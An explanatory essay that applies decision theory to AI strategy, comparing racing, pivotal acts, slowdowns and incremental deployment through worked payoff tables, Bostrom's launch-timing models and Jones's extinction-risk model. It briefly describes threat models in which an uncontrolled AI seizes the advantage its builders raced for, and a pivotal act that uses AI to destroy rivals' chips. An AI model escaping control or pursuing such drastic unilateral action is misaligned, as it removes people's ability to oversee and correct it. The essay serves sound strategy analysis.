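# How risk attitude changes the ranking of racing, pivotal acts, slowdown and incremental AI deployment

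## What are the strategies, and what does it mean to be risk-averse about them?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that could do nearly all mental work at least as well as the most competent people. Superintelligence means AI that would far surpass them. A 2023 survey of 2,778 experts, cited in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026), gave even odds that AI would outperform humans at almost every task by 2047, and many forecasters now expect AGI within a decade. Optimists hope that such systems will cure diseases and multiply wealth. Many of them also fear that a badly designed system could escape human control and kill everyone, or permanently strip humanity of power.

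People who agree on that danger still disagree about what to do. Some want their own country or company to reach powerful AI first, and others want everyone to slow down together. Much of the dispute is about facts, such as how hard the systems are to control and how rivals would behave, but part of it is about attitude to risk. Decision theory, the study of choice under uncertainty, treats an option as a gamble, meaning a list of possible results with a probability and a value for each. Two people can agree on the whole list and still choose differently because one of them gives more weight to the bad results.

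### Five strategies and a baseline

Racing means developing AI as fast as possible to gain a decisive lead over rivals, and accepting less safety work to do so. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) says that an actor races when its decisions are driven mainly by the goal of getting to AGI before others. Racers seek a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that its holder could dominate everyone else. According to the paper, the case for racing needs four things to be true: AGI is feasible soon, controlling it confers a decisive strategic advantage, a country's security depends heavily on who gets it, and somebody else is already racing or about to start.

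Even if all four hold, racing is a gamble. Rendall and colleagues point out that at most one party can win, and it may not be the one deciding whether to race. They also expect a race to make war more likely. Inspectors cannot count AI capabilities as they count missiles, so two governments might each enter a crisis believing that they would win it, and a government that expects a rival to pull ahead has a reason to strike early. They note that the political scientist James Fearon disagrees, because he thinks countermeasures could protect nuclear deterrents even against superintelligence. The last danger they describe is loss of control, in which the winner hurries to build an AI that it cannot control, and the AI gains the advantage that the winner was racing for.

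Early deployment means launching a transformative system now, although waiting would make it safer. Even an actor with no rivals could favour this, because about 170,000 people die every day and the system might save some of them. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares humanity to a patient with advanced heart disease deciding when to have a dangerous operation. A better surgeon may be available next year, but the patient may die before then. Bostrom's calculation covers only the interests of people already alive. Someone who also counts future generations has more to lose if the launch goes wrong, and will usually be willing to wait longer.

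A pivotal act is one actor's use of powerful AI to change the world so much that nobody else can build dangerous AI. Alignment researchers' usual example is a system that designs tiny machines to destroy the world's specialised AI chips. The actor is betting that a system strong enough to do this will follow instructions on its first major task, and that other governments will be unable or unwilling to fight back. People disagree bitterly about whether anyone should plan a pivotal act, and critics think that the intention alone would make a laboratory rash and its rivals hostile.

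A coordinated slowdown is an agreement among developers or states to limit the pace of AI development. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of the leading AI companies, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed a statement asking the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development if that becomes necessary (Fortune, 2026). In Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), one signatory, the OpenAI researcher Leo Gao, likens the coming burst of self-improving AI to a runaway nuclear chain reaction.

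A slowdown is a gamble on whether others will slow down too. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum represent the view of racing's supporters as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by defecting whatever the other does, although both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. Each side gets 3 if both hold back and 2 if both race, while a lone racer gets 4 and leaves the other side with 0. Only the order of these numbers matters, not their size. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reject this view, partly because one side's conduct can influence whether the other races at all. Anthropic has made its own restraint conditional on proof that others are holding back. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), Anthropic wrote in June 2026 that the world should have "the option to slow or temporarily pause", while OpenAI argued in a separate report that democratic governments, not companies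 acting alone, must set the rules. In extracts from its post printed by the Daily Caller News Foundation, Anthropic adds that a meaningful pause would need several well-funded laboratories in several countries to stop under the same conditions, with some way to check that none was secretly getting ahead.

Incremental deployment means releasing AI in small capability steps and correcting faults before the next step. In *How we think about safety and alignment*, OpenAI explains that it used to picture AGI as a single sudden moment but now sees it as one point in a series of increasingly useful systems, so the way to make the next system safe is to learn from the current one. In a case from July 2026, described in OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), the company gave some staff access to a model built for very long tasks, and the model failed in ways that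 pre-release tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, wrote new tests, added monitoring of the model's whole course of action, and then restored limited use. The correction worked, but on a fault that people noticed in time. The strategy depends on people noticing every serious fault in time, and on no rival overtaking the careful developer while it makes repairs. In *Planning for AGI and beyond*, OpenAI allowed that the balance of benefits and harms could shift enough to change its plans for continuous deployment.

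Standing aside means doing nothing while rivals go on building. It isn't safe, because the actor gets whatever future the others produce, which may be catastrophic or tolerable. Standing aside is mainly useful as a baseline for measuring the difference an actor's own strategy makes.

### Expected value, and two ways to dislike risk

The expected value of a gamble is the average of its possible values, each weighted by its probability. Buchak (2023), in *How Should Risk and Ambiguity Affect Our Charitable Giving?*, gives the example of a trip to the beach that is worth 2 if the day is cold, 3 if warm and 6 if hot, with probabilities of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4. Its expected value is 0.2 × 2 + 0.4 × 3 + 0.4 × 6 = 4. A risk-neutral person ranks options by expected value alone, and so is indifferent between this trip and an outing worth exactly 4 in any weather.

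A person is risk-averse if they always prefer a gamble to a mean-preserving spread of it. A mean-preserving spread shifts some probability toward both better and worse results while keeping the average the same. For example, an even chance of 25 or 75 is a mean-preserving spread of a certain 50. Theorists explain this preference in two quite different ways.

The older account explains risk aversion by how people value the results. If each extra unit of a good is worth less to a person than the one before, their utility function (the rule that turns amounts of the good into how much they matter) is concave, meaning it rises more and more slowly. If utility is the square root of the amount, for example, the certain 50 has a utility of about 7.07. The even chance of 25 or 75 has an average utility of about 6.83 (the mean of 5 and 8.66), so the person prefers the certain 50. They are still maximising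 an average, but of utility rather than the raw amounts.

Buchak's account keeps the values of the outcomes fixed but changes how much each part of the gamble counts. The beach trip is certain to bring at least 2, has a 0.8 probability of bringing 1 more, and has a 0.4 probability of bringing a further 3. Expected value multiplies each gain by its probability, which gives 2 + 0.8 × 1 + 0.4 × 3 = 4, the same as before. Someone who cares more about the worse outcomes may weight the two uncertain gains by less than their probabilities. In Buchak's illustration, the weights fall from 0.8 to 0.64 and from 0.4 to 0.16, so the trip is worth only 3.12.

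In general, sort the possible values from worst to best as u₁, u₂ and so on up to uₙ. The risk-weighted value is then

u₁ + r(chance of at least u₂) × (u₂ − u₁) + … + r(chance of uₙ) × (uₙ − uₙ₋₁)

where r is the person's risk function. It takes a probability and returns a weight, with r(0) = 0 and r(1) = 1, and it never falls as the probability rises. If r(p) = p, the formula is ordinary expected value. If r is convex, meaning that it shrinks small probabilities proportionally more than large ones, the worst results get more weight than their probability. Squaring the probability, r(p) = p², gives exactly the weights in the beach example.

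The standard proof that these differ in more than notation is a pair of choices devised by the economist Maurice Allais. Offered a certain million, or a gamble with an 89% chance of one million, a 10% chance of five million and a 1% chance of nothing, many people take the certain million. Offered an 11% chance of one million or a 10% chance of five million, the same people often take the 10% chance of five million. No utility function, however concave, produces both choices. The first choice requires the utility of one million to be more than ten elevenths of the utility of five million, and the second requires it to be less. Buchak's formula produces both, for instance when probabilities are squared and five million has twice the utility of one million.

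The choice between the accounts matters when the goodness of the whole world is at stake. A concave function then gives less weight to an improvement in an already good world than to an equal improvement in a bad one. Some theorists accept this, but it sounds odd if "equal" already measures how good the improvements are. With risk-weighting, a person can leave the scale of goodness unchanged and give more weight to the gamble's worse outcomes.

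Neither account covers cases in which nobody knows the probabilities. Buchak treats the dislike of such cases as ambiguity aversion, an attitude separate from risk aversion, and a person can have either one without the other. This matters for AI, where the probabilities are very unsettled.

### Bad worlds, or one's own wasted effort

So far, we have considered uncertainty about how good the world turns out to be. Many people who try to do good worry instead about the difference they make, meaning how much better the world is if they act than if they do nothing. Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues (2022), in *On the desire to make a difference*, distinguish aversion to risk in the total value in the world from aversion to risk in this difference.

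The two attitudes can give opposite advice. Hilary Greaves gives the example of work to prevent human extinction in an interview with Wiblin and Harris (2018), *Philosopher Hilary Greaves on moral cluelessness, population ethics, probability within a multiverse*. Someone who wants to be nearly certain of having made a difference should avoid such work, because the chance that one contribution prevents extinction is minuscule. But someone who wants above all to avoid terrible worlds has more reason to do it than a risk-neutral person.

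In AI strategy, outcome risk aversion means giving up some expected value to make very bad states of the world less likely. Difference-making risk aversion means giving up some expected value to be surer that one's own action does good rather than harm, compared with doing nothing. Greaves and colleagues think the second attitude conflicts with real benevolence, and they grant the "do nothing" baseline only for the sake of argument, since it may have no clear meaning. If a frontier laboratory closes, for example, it is unclear whether "doing nothing" means that its staff retire or that they go to work for a rival.

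The baseline also depends on who is deciding. Buchak makes this point about charity, where a lone giver must treat other people's giving as part of the background, but all givers together need not. Similarly, one company must take its rivals' plans as given, while a treaty conference is meant to change them.

### If survival is all that counts

Much of the public argument about AI assumes only two possible outcomes, survival or catastrophe. Under that assumption, outcome risk aversion doesn't affect how the strategies rank.

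The reason is that nearly everyone accepts that choices should respect stochastic dominance. Option B stochastically dominates option A if B gives at least as high a chance of reaching every level of value, and a higher chance for some level. Suppose the only outcomes are survival and catastrophe, and one strategy gives a 70% chance of survival and another 80%. Both are certain to do at least as well as catastrophe, and the second has a better chance of doing as well as survival, so it dominates. Anyone who respects dominance therefore prefers the second strategy, whatever their attitude to risk. A concave utility function changes the values of the two outcomes but not their order, and squaring the probabilities turns 0.7 and 0.8 into 0.49 and 0.64, which leaves the second strategy ahead.

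A small exception is the extreme case of a person who considers only the worst possible outcome. They give every probability short of certainty a weight of zero, so they are indifferent between a 70% and an 80% chance. This violates strict dominance, and hardly anyone would defend it.

Two people who care only about survival but disagree about racing must therefore disagree about the probabilities, and calling one of them more cautious doesn't explain the disagreement.

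Risk attitude starts to matter when there is an outcome between the best and the worst. Suppose catastrophe is worth 0, the best future 100, and a mediocre but permanent future 40. An even chance of 100 or 0 has an expected value of 50, which is higher than a certain 40. With squared probabilities, the gamble is worth only 0.25 × 100 = 25, so the risk-averse person takes the 40. AI strategy has many possible intermediate outcomes, such as life under a rival's AI, a long delay in which people go on dying of curable diseases, or a civilisation that survives its accidents in poor shape.

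The two-outcome result does not hold for difference-making risk aversion. Imagine ten equally likely states of the world, with survival worth 1 and catastrophe 0, and suppose that humanity survives in states 1 to 5 if the actor stands aside. Plan X also saves humanity in state 6, for a 60% chance of survival. Plan Y brings survival in states 4 to 10, a 70% chance, but causes catastrophe in states 1 to 3. Anyone who ranks the plans by their outcomes prefers Y. A difference-making risk-averse actor instead compares each plan with standing aside. X saves humanity in one state and changes nothing in the other nine, while Y saves it in five and causes catastrophe in three. With squared probabilities, X scores 0.01 and Y scores −1 + 0.49 + 0.25 = −0.26, so a person this averse to doing harm picks the plan that leaves humanity less likely to survive.

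### A worked example with invented numbers

A small table lets us compare the strategies under each risk attitude. Its numbers are invented, and only the orderings they produce matter. One actor, a leading company or state, doesn't know whether alignment (getting an AI system to do what its makers intend) will be easy or hard, or whether rivals would join a slowdown. This gives four possible states of the world, each with a probability of one quarter. Outcomes are valued from 0, a permanent catastrophe, to 100, the best future.

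| Strategy | Easy, rivals would join | Easy, rivals would not | Hard, rivals would join | Hard, rivals would not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standing aside | 40 | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| Racing (and early deployment) | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Pivotal act | 100 | 0 | 60 | 0 |
| Incremental deployment | 80 | 60 | 30 | 10 |
| Coordinated slowdown | 65 | 40 | 65 | 0 |

If the actor stands aside, rivals build powerful AI anyway. If alignment is easy, they can control what they build, and the actor gets w, the value of a future in which a rival controls powerful AI. Here w is 40. If alignment is hard, the rivals lose control and everybody gets 0.

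Racing scores 100 if alignment is easy and 0 if it is hard, regardless of what the rivals would have agreed to. Early deployment shares the row because it is also a bet that the system is already safe enough to launch. The row is generous to racing because it assumes that the racer wins and leaves out the war that Rendall and colleagues worry about.

In the pivotal-act row, rivals who would join a slowdown are assumed to tolerate the act, while those who would refuse are assumed to fight it, with permanently catastrophic results. If rivals give way and alignment is easy, the result is the best future. If rivals give way and alignment is hard, the act still stops everyone in time, assuming the actor can control a system limited to that one job. That outcome scores only 60 because it leaves the world controlled by a single actor, with alignment still unsolved. The 0 in the second column is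 the only entry in the table worse than standing aside in the same state.

Incremental deployment never reaches 100, because going in small steps delays the benefits. With easy alignment and cooperative rivals, it scores 80. If the rivals would not slow down, there is an even chance that one of them overtakes the careful actor, so the score is 60, the average of 80 and w. When alignment is hard, small steps expose some faults early enough to limit the damage, and they work better without pressure from rivals (30) than with it (10). These two scores must describe damaged worlds in which people survive. If the 30 instead stood for a 30% chance of the best future, the average would be the same, but a risk-averse person would value it less than a certain 30, and the row would need lower scores.

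The slowdown has a payoff of 65 whenever rivals join, because the extra time is enough to solve even the hard version of the problem. The payoff is 35 short of 100 because of the delay and the need to police the agreement. If rivals refuse, the actor slows down alone and gets the same payoff as standing aside, 40 or 0.

In all five rows, the rivals' attitude is fixed in advance, as if nothing the actor did could change it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum would object to this simplification.

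Each strategy gets three scores. The risk-neutral score is the mean of its four payoffs. The outcome-averse score is the risk-weighted value with r(p) = p². With four equally likely states, the chances of doing at least as well as the worst, second-worst, third-worst and best payoff are 1, 3/4, 1/2 and 1/4. Their squares are 16/16, 9/16, 4/16 and 1/16. The weights are the gaps between successive squares, counting 0 after the last: 7/16 on the worst payoff, 5/16 on the next, then 3/16, and 1/16 on the best. The difference-making score applies the same weights to the differences between the strategy's payoff and the standing-aside payoff in each state, sorted from worst to best. A negative difference means the actor has made things worse. Scores are comparable only under the same rule.

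Incremental deployment, for example, has a mean payoff of (80 + 60 + 30 + 10) / 4 = 45. Sorted from worst to best, its payoffs are 10, 30, 60 and 80, so its outcome-averse score is (7 × 10 + 5 × 30 + 3 × 60 + 1 × 80) / 16 = 480 / 16 = 30. Subtracting the payoffs of standing aside leaves differences of 40, 20, 30 and 10, in the table's order. Sorted and weighted the same way, these differences give (7 × 10 + 5 × 20 + 3 × 30 + 1 × 40) / 16 = 300 / 16 = 18.75.

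The state with easy alignment and unwilling rivals has the second-best payoff in the row but the second-smallest difference, because the world would have done tolerably well there without the actor's help. The payoff of 60 in that state also slightly overstates how well incremental deployment does, since it averages over the chance of being overtaken. Splitting the state into two halves, worth 80 and 40, lowers the outcome-averse score from 30 to about 29.4 and the difference-making score from 18.75 to about 16.9.

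## Which strategy does risk-neutral reasoning favour?

The risk-neutral ranking in the worked example is racing (50), incremental deployment (45), the coordinated slowdown (42.5), the pivotal act (40) and standing aside (20).

Racing ranks first because of the numbers in the table; risk neutrality alone does not favour it. Racing yields either 100 or 0, so its average is 100 times its chance of success. That chance is 50% in the table, and it must exceed 45% for racing to beat incremental deployment. An equally risk-neutral person who put it at 40% and left the other rows alone would choose incremental deployment.

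Small changes to the table's assumptions would eliminate racing's advantage. The table assumes that the racer beats its rivals. Suppose instead that it may lose, and then gets the same as if it had stood aside. Racing is then worth 20 plus 30 times the chance of winning. That comes to 45 when the chance is five in six, so a one-in-six chance that a rival finishes first is enough to eliminate the advantage. A one-in-ten chance that the race ends in a war as bad as permanent catastrophe would also be enough on its own, since 0.9 × 50 is 45.

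Every row depends on p, the chance that alignment is easy. If rivals are still equally likely to join a slowdown or refuse, racing is worth 100p, incremental deployment 20 + 50p and the slowdown 32.5 + 20p. Racing ranks first if p is above about 41%, and the slowdown ranks first below that. Incremental deployment never ranks first, although near 41% all three are within about half a point of each other.

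The ranking can also change with the rivals' attitude. If the chance that they would join a slowdown rises from one half to two thirds, the slowdown scores 50, the same as racing. The pivotal act scores higher, at about 53, because the table assumes that rivals willing to slow down would also tolerate a pivotal act. That assumption probably makes the pivotal act's score too high.

The value of each future, taken as given so far, depends on whose lives count. Bostrom has counted them in two ways and reached nearly opposite conclusions about whether to hurry.

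### The case for a very long delay

Bostrom's 2003 paper *Astronomical Waste* begins with an apparent argument for speed. If humanity eventually spreads through nearby galaxies, it could support vastly more people than live now, so every year of delay means that an enormous number of good lives are never lived. A utilitarian who counts possible future people as much as living ones might conclude that speed matters most.

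Bostrom draws the opposite conclusion. An existential catastrophe, one that wipes out humanity or permanently ruins its prospects, loses the whole future, while a delay loses only part of it. Galaxies last for billions of years, and if the good future lasted one billion, a delay of ten million years would lose 1% of it. One extra percentage point of existential risk has the same expected loss. Cutting the risk by one percentage point is therefore worth a delay of about ten million years, or longer if the future would last longer.

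This argument involves no risk aversion, because it counts a 1% chance of losing everything as exactly as bad as a certain loss of 1%. A risk-neutral person who cares about future generations can therefore have an overwhelming reason not to race, if going slowly lowers existential risk. The argument favours whatever lowers that risk, so someone who is convinced that racing does could use it to defend racing.

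Besides losing time, waiting also leaves humanity exposed to other dangers, such as engineered pandemics, that could destroy it in the meantime. Bostrom describes a model by Binder (2021) that weighs this background risk against the one-off risk of launching superintelligence. In this model, the best time to launch is when the proportional rate of safety improvement has fallen to the level of the background risk.

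### Counting only people alive today

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* leaves future generations out. Bostrom begins with a choice between launching superintelligence at once and never launching it. Without it, the average person has about 40 years left, which is roughly world life expectancy at birth (73) minus the world's median age (a little over 30). He supposes that with it, medicine could hold everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07% a year, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years.

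If the launch kills everyone with probability x, life expectancy after launching is (1 − x) × 1,400 years. This exceeds 40 years if x is below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%.

The threshold is so high because 1,400 years is so much longer than 40. If superintelligence let people expect only 60 years instead of 40, the highest risk worth running would be 33%. Bostrom thinks that 1,400 is a conservative figure, since superintelligence could also prevent many accidents and infections. But he does not offer 97% as an acceptable risk. The model leaves out the option that most advocates of caution want, which is to launch later, when it is safer.

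### How long to wait

Bostrom's next model adds that option. Each year before the launch, one in 40 people dies and safety research cuts the risk of a catastrophic launch by a fixed proportion.

Suppose launching now carries a 50% risk, and research cuts that risk by a tenth every year. Waiting one year lowers it to 45%, a gain of 5 percentage points. Waiting also brings a 2.5% chance of dying first and losing an even chance of a long life, an expected loss of about 1.25 points, so it is clearly worthwhile. Once the risk is down to 10%, another year would gain only 1 point and lose about 2.25, so launching is better. Launching becomes the better choice when the risk falls below about 19%.

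In general, it is best to launch when the risk has fallen to

(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r)

where m₀ is the yearly death rate before the launch (1/40), m₁ is the death rate after a successful one (1/1,400), and r is the rate at which the launch risk falls. (For a proportional fall of g a year, r = −ln(1 − g), which is close to g when g is small.) If the risk is already below this level, the best plan is to launch immediately. The table gives this level for several rates of safety progress, with the delays that Bostrom calculates for three starting risks.

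| Yearly fall in risk | Launch when risk is down to | Wait if risk starts at 20% | Wait if it starts at 50% | Wait if it starts at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97% | none | none | none |
| 1% | 69% | none | none | 14.3 years |
| 10% | 19% | 8.1 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |
| 99% | 0.5% | 9.5 months | 11.9 months | 1.1 years |

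Both very slow and very fast progress favour an early launch. When progress is slow, a year of waiting adds almost no safety, so waiting mostly means that more people die before launch. When progress is fast, it is worth waiting until the risk is very low, but that happens soon. Long delays are best at intermediate rates of progress or when the starting risk is extreme. For example, at a starting risk of 99% and progress of 0.1% a year, the best delay is 58 years.

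The best delay depends on how people value distant years. If they discount the future by 3% a year, the centuries after a successful launch count for much less. With a starting risk of 50% and progress of 1% a year, this discounting raises the best delay from zero to 29 years. If life after the launch would also be twice as good as life now, the best delay is zero again. Making utility concave in years of life generally lengthens the delay somewhat.

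### Swift to harbor, slow to berth

Safety research probably won't advance at a constant rate. Researchers can study only weaker systems until AGI exists, but then they can test AGI itself under controlled conditions and use it to speed up their work. Bostrom expects a "safety windfall" at that point, followed by diminishing returns as researchers use up the easier improvements.

In one of his scenarios, AGI is five years away and the risk falls by 10% a year until it arrives. Then the risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for about four months, 25% a year for the next year, 10% a year for five more years, and 2% a year after that. If the risk is 20% at the outset, the best pause after AGI arrives is 3.6 months, which is exactly the length of the fastest phase. If it is 50%, the best pause is 1.3 years, which also takes in the next phase. (These calculations include discounting and mildly concave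 utility, so they are not strictly risk-neutral.)

Bostrom finds that reaching AGI quickly is often best, because a month of research after AGI adds more safety than a month before it. When the actor in this scenario can also choose how fast to reach AGI, and the risk starts at 20%, the best launch date is 1.3 years from the start instead of more than five. He sums this up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that the actor should move quickly to AGI and then pause briefly before full deployment.

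This plan combines the speed of racing with the caution of incremental deployment, and the two may be incompatible. An actor can pause alone only while its lead lasts, and Bostrom himself puts current leads at a few months, so a pause of 1.3 years would require rivals to stop too. He suggests that the US and China might agree to suspend large training runs for a limited time, perhaps with inspectors to check that the biggest AI centres are idle. Without such a deal, an actor that rushes to AGI and then finds a rival two months behind is in much the same position as an ordinary racer.

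Bostrom also lets the actor run safety tests, which dangerous systems tend to fail. The best plan is then to decide when to launch based on the results instead of fixing a date in advance. Compared with the best fixed pause, testing in the scenario just described lengthens the average wait from 1.5 to 3 years and cuts the risk at launch from 15.1% to 11.5%. In another scenario, passed tests allow an earlier launch, which shortens the average wait from 6.3 to 4.2 years but slightly raises the risk at launch. Testing increases expected utility in both scenarios. The benefit depends on whether decision-makers will delay when a test goes badly.

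### Why the two answers differ

The gap between millions of years and a few months comes mostly from whose lives count. If the launch risk is 20% and falls by 10% a year, someone who counts only existing people waits 8.1 months and launches at a risk of about 19%. Now suppose that other dangers have a 0.1% chance of destroying humanity each year (an invented figure). For someone who cares about the whole long-run future, individual deaths before the launch matter little compared with the generations to come, so the main reason not to wait is that 0.1% risk. Replacing the 2.5% death rate with 0.1% and setting m₁ to zero gives a wait of about 29 years and a launch risk of about 1%. Both people are maximising an expected value, and neither is more risk-averse than the other in the decision-theoretic sense.

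The answer also varies among people alive today. With the same 10% progress, Bostrom's formula implies that a person who expects to live another 10 years should accept a launch risk of 48%, while one who expects another 60 should wait until the risk falls to 13%. Bostrom thinks that giving the worst off extra weight would probably favour an earlier launch, because the old, the sick and the poor have less to lose and less time to wait.

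Critics object to leaving future people out of the calculation. The mathematician Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead!*, points out that many living people care about future generations, so counting only their own remaining years misses part of what they want. He doubts that the average person would accept even a 1% chance of an AI apocalypse for the prospect of living to 1,000. He also thinks nobody should launch superintelligence without the consent of a solid majority of the world's population, an issue Bostrom's paper does not discuss. One reader of Bostrom's online version commented that, by the same reasoning, earlier generations should have gambled everything on slim chances of immortality.

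Bostrom replied to readers that he sees this way of counting as only one component of a more complicated moral view. He also thinks it resembles how governments behave, since they spend far more on their current citizens than on people of the distant future. That seems a fair defence of doing the calculation, but not a reason to act on the result alone.

The other big assumption is how fast waiting lowers risk. If waiting does nothing for safety, even *Astronomical Waste* gives no reason to wait, because background dangers keep accumulating. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) gives a condition for a single AI lab that pauses and then resumes the same path. A month's pause is worthwhile only if that month's research removes more hazard from the path ahead than the lab's existing systems create during the pause. For example, if the remaining hazard is 30 percentage points and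 a month of research removes 2% of it, the pause is worthwhile only if it adds less than 0.6 points of hazard. This simple rule does not hold when computing power is growing, because the lab has more of it when it resumes.

Both of Bostrom's papers assume a single planner can choose the date. Models in which states respond to one another, such as *Are we Doomed to an AI Race* (2026), need a different analysis. There too, a pause can be a state's best choice if the risk of catastrophe is high enough.

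### Which strategy suits which world

In *Analysis of Global AI Governance Strategies*, written for the research group Convergence Analysis, Martin, Bullock and Katzke (2024) compare three whole strategies instead of launch dates. Cooperative development uses national and international rules to keep trustworthy developers ahead, so that their systems can defend everyone against dangerous ones. Under strategic advantage, the US or an alliance takes over its AI labs, formally or in effect, and speeds up development to gain a dominant position. A global moratorium slows or halts work above some level of capability, mainly by controlling computing power. In the worked example's terms, strategic advantage is racing by a state, and the moratorium is a strict coordinated slowdown. Cooperative development is closest to incremental deployment but depends more on shared rules.

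They ask which strategy looks best for each level of alignment difficulty and each length of time until AI can do any remote worker's job. If that is more than 20 years away, they favour cooperative development however hard alignment is. If it is under five years away and alignment is easy, they favour strategic advantage, because there is little time to build cooperation and dangerous systems could spread quickly. If alignment is very hard and the time is not long, they favour a moratorium, because it then makes no difference who wins the race. They also lean towards a moratorium if the time is extremely short (which meant 2027 when they wrote in December 2024), even if alignment is easier, because misuse and conflict would still be dangerous.

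These are informed opinions that don't rest on a calculation of payoffs. Martin and colleagues took the three strategies from a literature review and discussions with experts, then used their own judgement to map which one each situation favours. They assume all three are feasible in principle, though they think the moratorium would be the hardest to achieve. They also assume a reader who starts out roughly indifferent between the three, which they admit is unrealistic.

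Each cell of the map also assumes that the decision-maker knows how hard alignment is and how much time is left, which nobody does. Knowing which strategy wins in each situation is not enough to choose under uncertainty, because the size of each win matters too. In the worked example, incremental deployment is the best choice in only one of the four states, where it scores just 10, yet it has the second-highest average.

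One reader of the comparison argued that even a modest chance of hard alignment should favour a moratorium, unless it was likely to block good AI forever, because misalignment would be so much worse than delay. This argument rests on expected value and doesn't require risk aversion. A co-author agreed that fully accounting for the uncertainty would probably favour a moratorium more heavily than their map does. But he added that if alignment is feasible, a half-successful moratorium could be the worst result, because careful developers would lose the lead they need to build defences against somebody else's dangerous AI.

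## How much extinction risk is acceptable as aversion to bad outcomes grows?

Bostrom's timing models measure the benefits of AI mainly in extra years of life. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the economist Charles Jones instead begins by asking how much extinction risk a huge increase in wealth would justify.

### How long to leave the AI running

A planner switches on an AI that makes consumption per person grow at a rate g. Each year of use also carries a probability δ of killing everyone. After T years, consumption has multiplied by e^(gT), and the chance that humanity has survived is e^(−δT). With g at 10% and δ at 1%, ten years of use would multiply consumption by about 2.7 and leave about a 90% chance of survival. For simplicity, all the growth and danger arrive at once, and the survivors then consume the same amount forever. Death has a utility of zero, and no future in the model has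 a lower utility.

The planner must decide whether to use AI for another year. Doing so raises consumption by a fraction g but carries a probability δ that everyone dies. The expected loss depends on the value of a year of life, which Jones measures in years of consumption and calls v. Another year of AI is worthwhile as long as δ × v is less than g, so the planner stops when v reaches g/δ.

For an average American, v is now about 6. Jones values a 40-year-old's life at $10 million, or about $250,000 for each of the 40 years that person might have left. Average consumption is about $40,000 a year.

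As people get richer, v rises, because an extra dollar matters less to them and staying alive matters more. How fast it rises depends on the utility function. Jones uses a standard one, u(c) = ū + c^(1−γ)/(1−γ), which becomes ū + log c when γ is 1. The constant ū makes being alive better than being dead, and γ measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. When γ is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of utility, so utility grows without limit. When γ is above 1, each doubling adds less than the one before, and utility never rises above ū.

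If today's consumption is 1 and today's v is 6, then v equals 6 + log c when γ is 1, 7c − 1 when γ is 2, and 6.5c² − 0.5 when γ is 3. With g at 10% and δ at 1%, the planner stops when v reaches 10. To reach that point, consumption must rise about 55-fold when γ is 1 (log utility), but only about 57% when γ is 2.

| γ | Consumption multiplies by | Years of use | Total extinction risk |
|---|---|---|---|
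| 1 (log utility) | 55 | 40 | 33% |
| 2 | 1.57 | 4.5 | 4% |
| 3 | 1.27 | 2.4 | 2% |

So a planner with log utility accepts a one-in-three chance of ending humanity, and one with only somewhat more curvature accepts one in 25.

At δ = 2%, the planner never switches the AI on, whatever the value of γ, because the ratio g/δ is 5 and a year of life is already worth 6. The break-even risk is a sixth of the growth rate, or about 1.7% a year. Jones made up the 1% and 2% values of δ for illustration and thinks the real uncertainty covers both. For a planner with log utility, a disagreement of one percentage point about the annual extinction risk can therefore change the best choice from 40 years of AI to none.

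The acceptable risk also depends on how rich people are. If γ is 2, someone who consumes half the American average has a v of only 2.5 and would switch on the AI at any annual risk below 4%. In *At what point do we decide AI's risks outweigh its promise?*, a 2024 interview for the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research, Jones says that the entrepreneurs who design AI may tolerate more risk than the average person.

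### Why infinite wealth does not help much

In Jones's second model, the planner either adopts AI permanently or never adopts it, and the only danger from adoption is a one-off extinction risk. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year, so life expectancy is 100 years. The planner discounts the future at 1% a year, after allowing for births. The table shows the highest extinction risk at which adoption is still worthwhile. One of its cases is a singularity, in which AI makes consumption infinite immediately.

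| γ | 10% growth | Singularity | 10% growth, death rate halved | Singularity, death rate halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 27% | 27% |

When γ is 2, infinite consumption raises the acceptable risk only from 4.9% to 7.1%, because utility has a ceiling. The most anyone can get from a year of life is 7, and the average American already gets 6, so unlimited wealth can add at most one seventh of the ceiling. Ordinary growth of 2% a year would close half of that gap in discounted terms, which leaves a gain of one fourteenth, or 7.1%. A planner who risks more than that loses on average.

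If γ is 1 or less, utility has no ceiling, so infinite consumption gives infinite utility and any risk short of certain extinction is acceptable. Jones finds this unappealing and notes that economists mostly work with values above 1.

### The exception for longer lives

In the right-hand half of the table, AI also halves the death rate, so people live to 200 on average. This raises the acceptable risk for γ = 3 from 1.9% to 27%. Curvature hardly matters here because in this model it applies only to consumption. The planner adds up years of life linearly, so a year lost to extinction cancels a year gained from medicine. Jones describes the two as being in the same units.

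Tom Houlden (2024), in an extension of *The AI Dilemma*, explains why these cutoffs settle near 25%. Discounting of 1% and a death rate of 1% together reduce the value of future years by 2% a year, so a lifetime is worth 1/0.02 = 50 years at full value. Halving the death rate lowers the 2% to 1.5%, which raises the lifetime's worth to about 67 years. A planner would therefore accept an extinction risk of up to about 25%, because a 75% chance of 67 years is worth about the same as a certain 50.

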